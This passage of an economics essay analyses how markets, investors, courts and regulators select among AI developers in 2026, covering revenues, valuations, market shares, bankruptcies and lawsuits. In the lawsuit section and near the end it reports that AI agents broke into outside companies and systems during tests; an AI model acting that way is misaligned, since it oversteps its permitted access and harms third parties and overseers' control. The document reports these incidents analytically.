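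Anthropic needs much less help with its current costs. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third. Nolan reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs more than capacity under long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion. A strict profit maximizer would run such a programme only if it helped to hire and keep staff. Even with the programme, Anthropic has earned more revenue than OpenAI.

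Anthropic's accounts also show a much larger net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). But $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, recorded because the company's convertible notes, debt that can turn into shares, had become more valuable.

Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million shares at $83 each, for about $79 billion before fees. That would cover operating losses at the third-quarter rate for 35 years. Its spending commitments are a far greater risk, since they equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for them. OpenAI has made much the same bet. If demand for AI stopped growing, both companies could run short of money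 at once, and their failure would not show which of them was better run.

Other developers can draw on profits from other businesses. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. Its AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter but spent $16.44 billion on capital projects, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Google has its advertising business but still announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

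### What investors reward

When investors cover the losses, which companies can keep going depends on what those investors believe. They do not seem to look for current profit. Investors valued Anthropic at 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue and OpenAI at 31 times, although OpenAI had the larger losses. This can still be rational if they expect OpenAI's profits to come later, but it means that neither company has had to fund its growth from retained earnings.

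These beliefs change quickly. Anthropic was worth $183 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Less than a year later, it was worth eight times as much. Shortly before the share sale, one shareholder suggested aiming for a valuation of about $1 trillion, Deutscher reports. On the first day of trading the price reached $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It closed 16 per cent lower, at just over $97, though the company's prospects are very unlikely to have worsened that much in an afternoon.

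AI shares fell sharply that autumn. In October OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month before. Landymore writes that the gap added to talk of a bubble (*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 per cent (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). The main index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

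A company whose shares lose a quarter of their value must sell a third more of them to raise the same amount. OpenAI faced some of this pressure when it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having first sought $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). But AI companies could still raise money. Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering in history while US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The fall in share prices also hit AI companies together, so it did little to separate good ones from bad.

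Shareholders who want more profit from Anthropic have little power to demand it. Nolan reports that a special share structure leaves control with the seven cofounders. The threat of a takeover, which Dutta and Radner thought might discipline managers, is therefore weak. Unhappy shareholders cannot replace the people in charge, but they can sell, which lowers the price of the next share issue.

### How quickly the leaders change places

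Market shares among AI developers have shifted much faster than in the manufacturing industries that economists usually study. The table shows how Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares of their combined revenue have changed.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.4 billion | 29% |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | 45% |
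| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 63% |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 63% |

Anthropic's share rose from 29 to 63 per cent in nine months. The same change would take 29 years with a growth gap of 5 percentage points a year, the gap between the two types of laundry.

Dina notes that Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This difference exaggerates Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI but probably did not create it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, and the marketplaces would have to keep more than four fifths of that money to bring Anthropic down to OpenAI's level.

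In the second quarter, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's doubled. If it had kept doubling every quarter, OpenAI would have had less than 1 per cent of their combined revenue within a year and a half. But the ratio stopped rising in the third quarter, when OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50 per cent and Anthropic's by 47 per cent.

OpenAI recovered by changing what it did. According to Deutscher, its president, Greg Brockman, said growth picked up after the company launched its model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Dina adds price cuts and a push into AI agents, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* mentions demand for business products. Anthropic had focused on business customers from early on. OpenAI had sold mainly to consumers, but Landymore reports that most of its revenue now comes from businesses too. Anthropic also had to charge less, and its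 price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The companies learned and copied, which halted selection between them before either was in danger.

Revenue growth is also an uncertain sign of a model's success, because a developer can grow by leasing computers to its competitors even if few customers want its own model. Revenue in SpaceX's AI segment nearly tripled between the second and third quarters, but Gerut (2026) explains in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that this includes income from computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX had also bought the coding company Cursor.

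The leading supplier of language models to businesses has changed less often than the leading model. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that OpenAI had half of the business market in 2023 and Anthropic had 12 per cent. It estimated that by mid-2025 Anthropic had 32 per cent and OpenAI had 25. The lead changed once in those two years, and Anthropic was still ahead with corporate customers in late 2026.

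Models lose the lead much sooner. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for most of the site's first year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro took first place that August and xAI's Grok 3 did so in February 2025, with OpenAI regaining the lead in between. These votes measure what people like in a short exchange, and other tests often rank the same models differently.

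Meanwhile, all models keep becoming more capable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the research organization METR (2026) estimates that the length of task a leading model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. At that rate, a leading model that did not improve for three months would manage tasks only 56 per cent as long as the new leader's.

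Selection on this scale has too little time to act on a trait that belongs to one model. Even if the revenue of the model's developer doubled every quarter relative to a competitor's, the competitor would take about 20 months to fall from half of the market to 1 per cent, and by then both would have replaced their models several times. A trait can last longer if the developer builds it into each new model or if it belongs to the company, like an early focus on business customers, long contracts for computing or a reputation that attracts investors. The focus on business customers seems to have helped for at least a year, until OpenAI adopted it too.

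### Companies that closed or were absorbed

None of the largest developers has closed since 2023. Several smaller ones lost their independence, or most of their staff, without going bankrupt. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the employees of Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. In June Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, a company developing AI agents. In August Google licensed the technology of Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters, and rehired its founders. xAI and Cursor both became part of SpaceX.

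There is no complete count of such deals, and not all of them are signs of failure. Cursor's sale may have rewarded its owners for success. Inflection's staff left a company that had struggled to compete, but their skills and methods stayed in use at Microsoft, so the exit might not count as a loss if we measure the survival of practices rather than companies. These exits are therefore weak evidence of how accurately the market selects good methods.

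Character.AI is the clearest failure. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion, but it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Futurism, 2026). It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The lawsuits may not fully explain the bankruptcy, because the company had also lost its founders two years earlier and was competing with general chatbots from much richer companies.

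In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3 per cent of the old valuation. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer. If the court approves the sale, the investors will have lost nearly all their money, and the product will continue without the users at the centre of the lawsuits. The first of those lawsuits dates from October 2024, about two years before the auction. That is quick compared with selection through growth, but leading models improved enormously in that time.

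### Lawsuits, investigations and a forced withdrawal

Courts and regulators select firms differently from customers, because they can penalize harm to people who never bought the product. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 because OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models gained access to real outside systems during security tests, and Nolan found that the S-1 lists these incidents among the risks.

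None of these cases has yet cost a developer much. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For OpenAI, that would be $1.2 billion at its third-quarter rate of turnover. Investors already cover nine times that amount for the company every quarter, so a fine alone would not change which developers survive. The Commission's power to restrict access to the European market could matter far more.

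The US government has used a similar power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 144 per cent in the quarter that included most of the withdrawal. But some customers may have tried OpenAI's new model, which came out the same month, and stayed with it. Nobody can tell from the quarterly totals how much of OpenAI's recovery came from a better product and how much from the withdrawal of Anthropic's models.

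Anthropic also lost a large customer after it refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Particle News, officials then labelled the company a supply chain risk and the Pentagon ended its contracts, a decision Anthropic is contesting in court. This is a rare case of a developer visibly losing business because it restricted how its models could be used. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in revenue a few months later, but a smaller developer that relied on government contracts might not have recovered.

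### Why developers cannot easily agree to slow down

If only one developer limits its models, it may lose customers to the others. If all developers adopted the same limit, none would lose customers to competitors because of it. They could try to agree on one, but antitrust law makes that risky.

In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that work on safety did not need to wait for an exemption.

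Regulators have reason to distrust such agreements. In the earlier example of two firms whose agents had the same sales cap, the cap raised both profits and prices, so an outsider could not tell from these results whether the firms wanted safety or more money. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

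The lawsuit could discourage joint restraint even if the subscribers lose, because executives may avoid discussing it while the case continues. In November several nonprofits also sued the leading developers, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If a court or legislature imposed a limit on every developer, they would not need to agree on one among themselves.

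### Whether advertised caution has helped or hurt

Anthropic is the best-known developer that presents itself as cautious. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning its charter names a public purpose besides profit, and it describes its mission as the responsible development of advanced AI. Its growth is a counterexample to the claim that a developer that advertises caution must lose to less cautious ones, but it does not show that caution helped.

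Observers mostly credit Anthropic's product for its rise. Axios attributes the company's lead in June 2026 largely to its early focus on businesses. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* points to Claude's coding ability and to Mythos, a model that found more than 10,000 unknown security flaws in major operating systems. The timing supports this view. Anthropic advertised caution both when OpenAI was far larger and after overtaking it, so caution alone cannot explain the change, although customers may have come to value caution more as they gave agents more to do.

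Legal form also does not distinguish the AI companies that grew from those that failed. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation too, and so was Inflection, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft.

With so few developers, the observed result could be due to chance. If caution makes no difference, the most cautious of five leading developers will still come first one time in five. Product quality and caution may also have a common cause. Nolan reports that many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its safety mission, and that the company warns in its S-1 that they might leave if they feel it is not living up to that mission. If advertised caution attracts good researchers who build better models, then product quality is one way that caution helps a company succeed, and the two are not competing explanations. Advertised caution may also differ from actual caution, since Anthropic's models,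 like OpenAI's, broke into outside systems during tests.

The cost of a particular limit is easier to estimate. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. If it lost all of this revenue by enforcing those rules, it would make up a 7 per cent loss in about 17 days at the third quarter's rate of growth. A company growing by 5 per cent a year would need about 18 months, so fast growth has made this kind of restraint unusually cheap for Anthropic.
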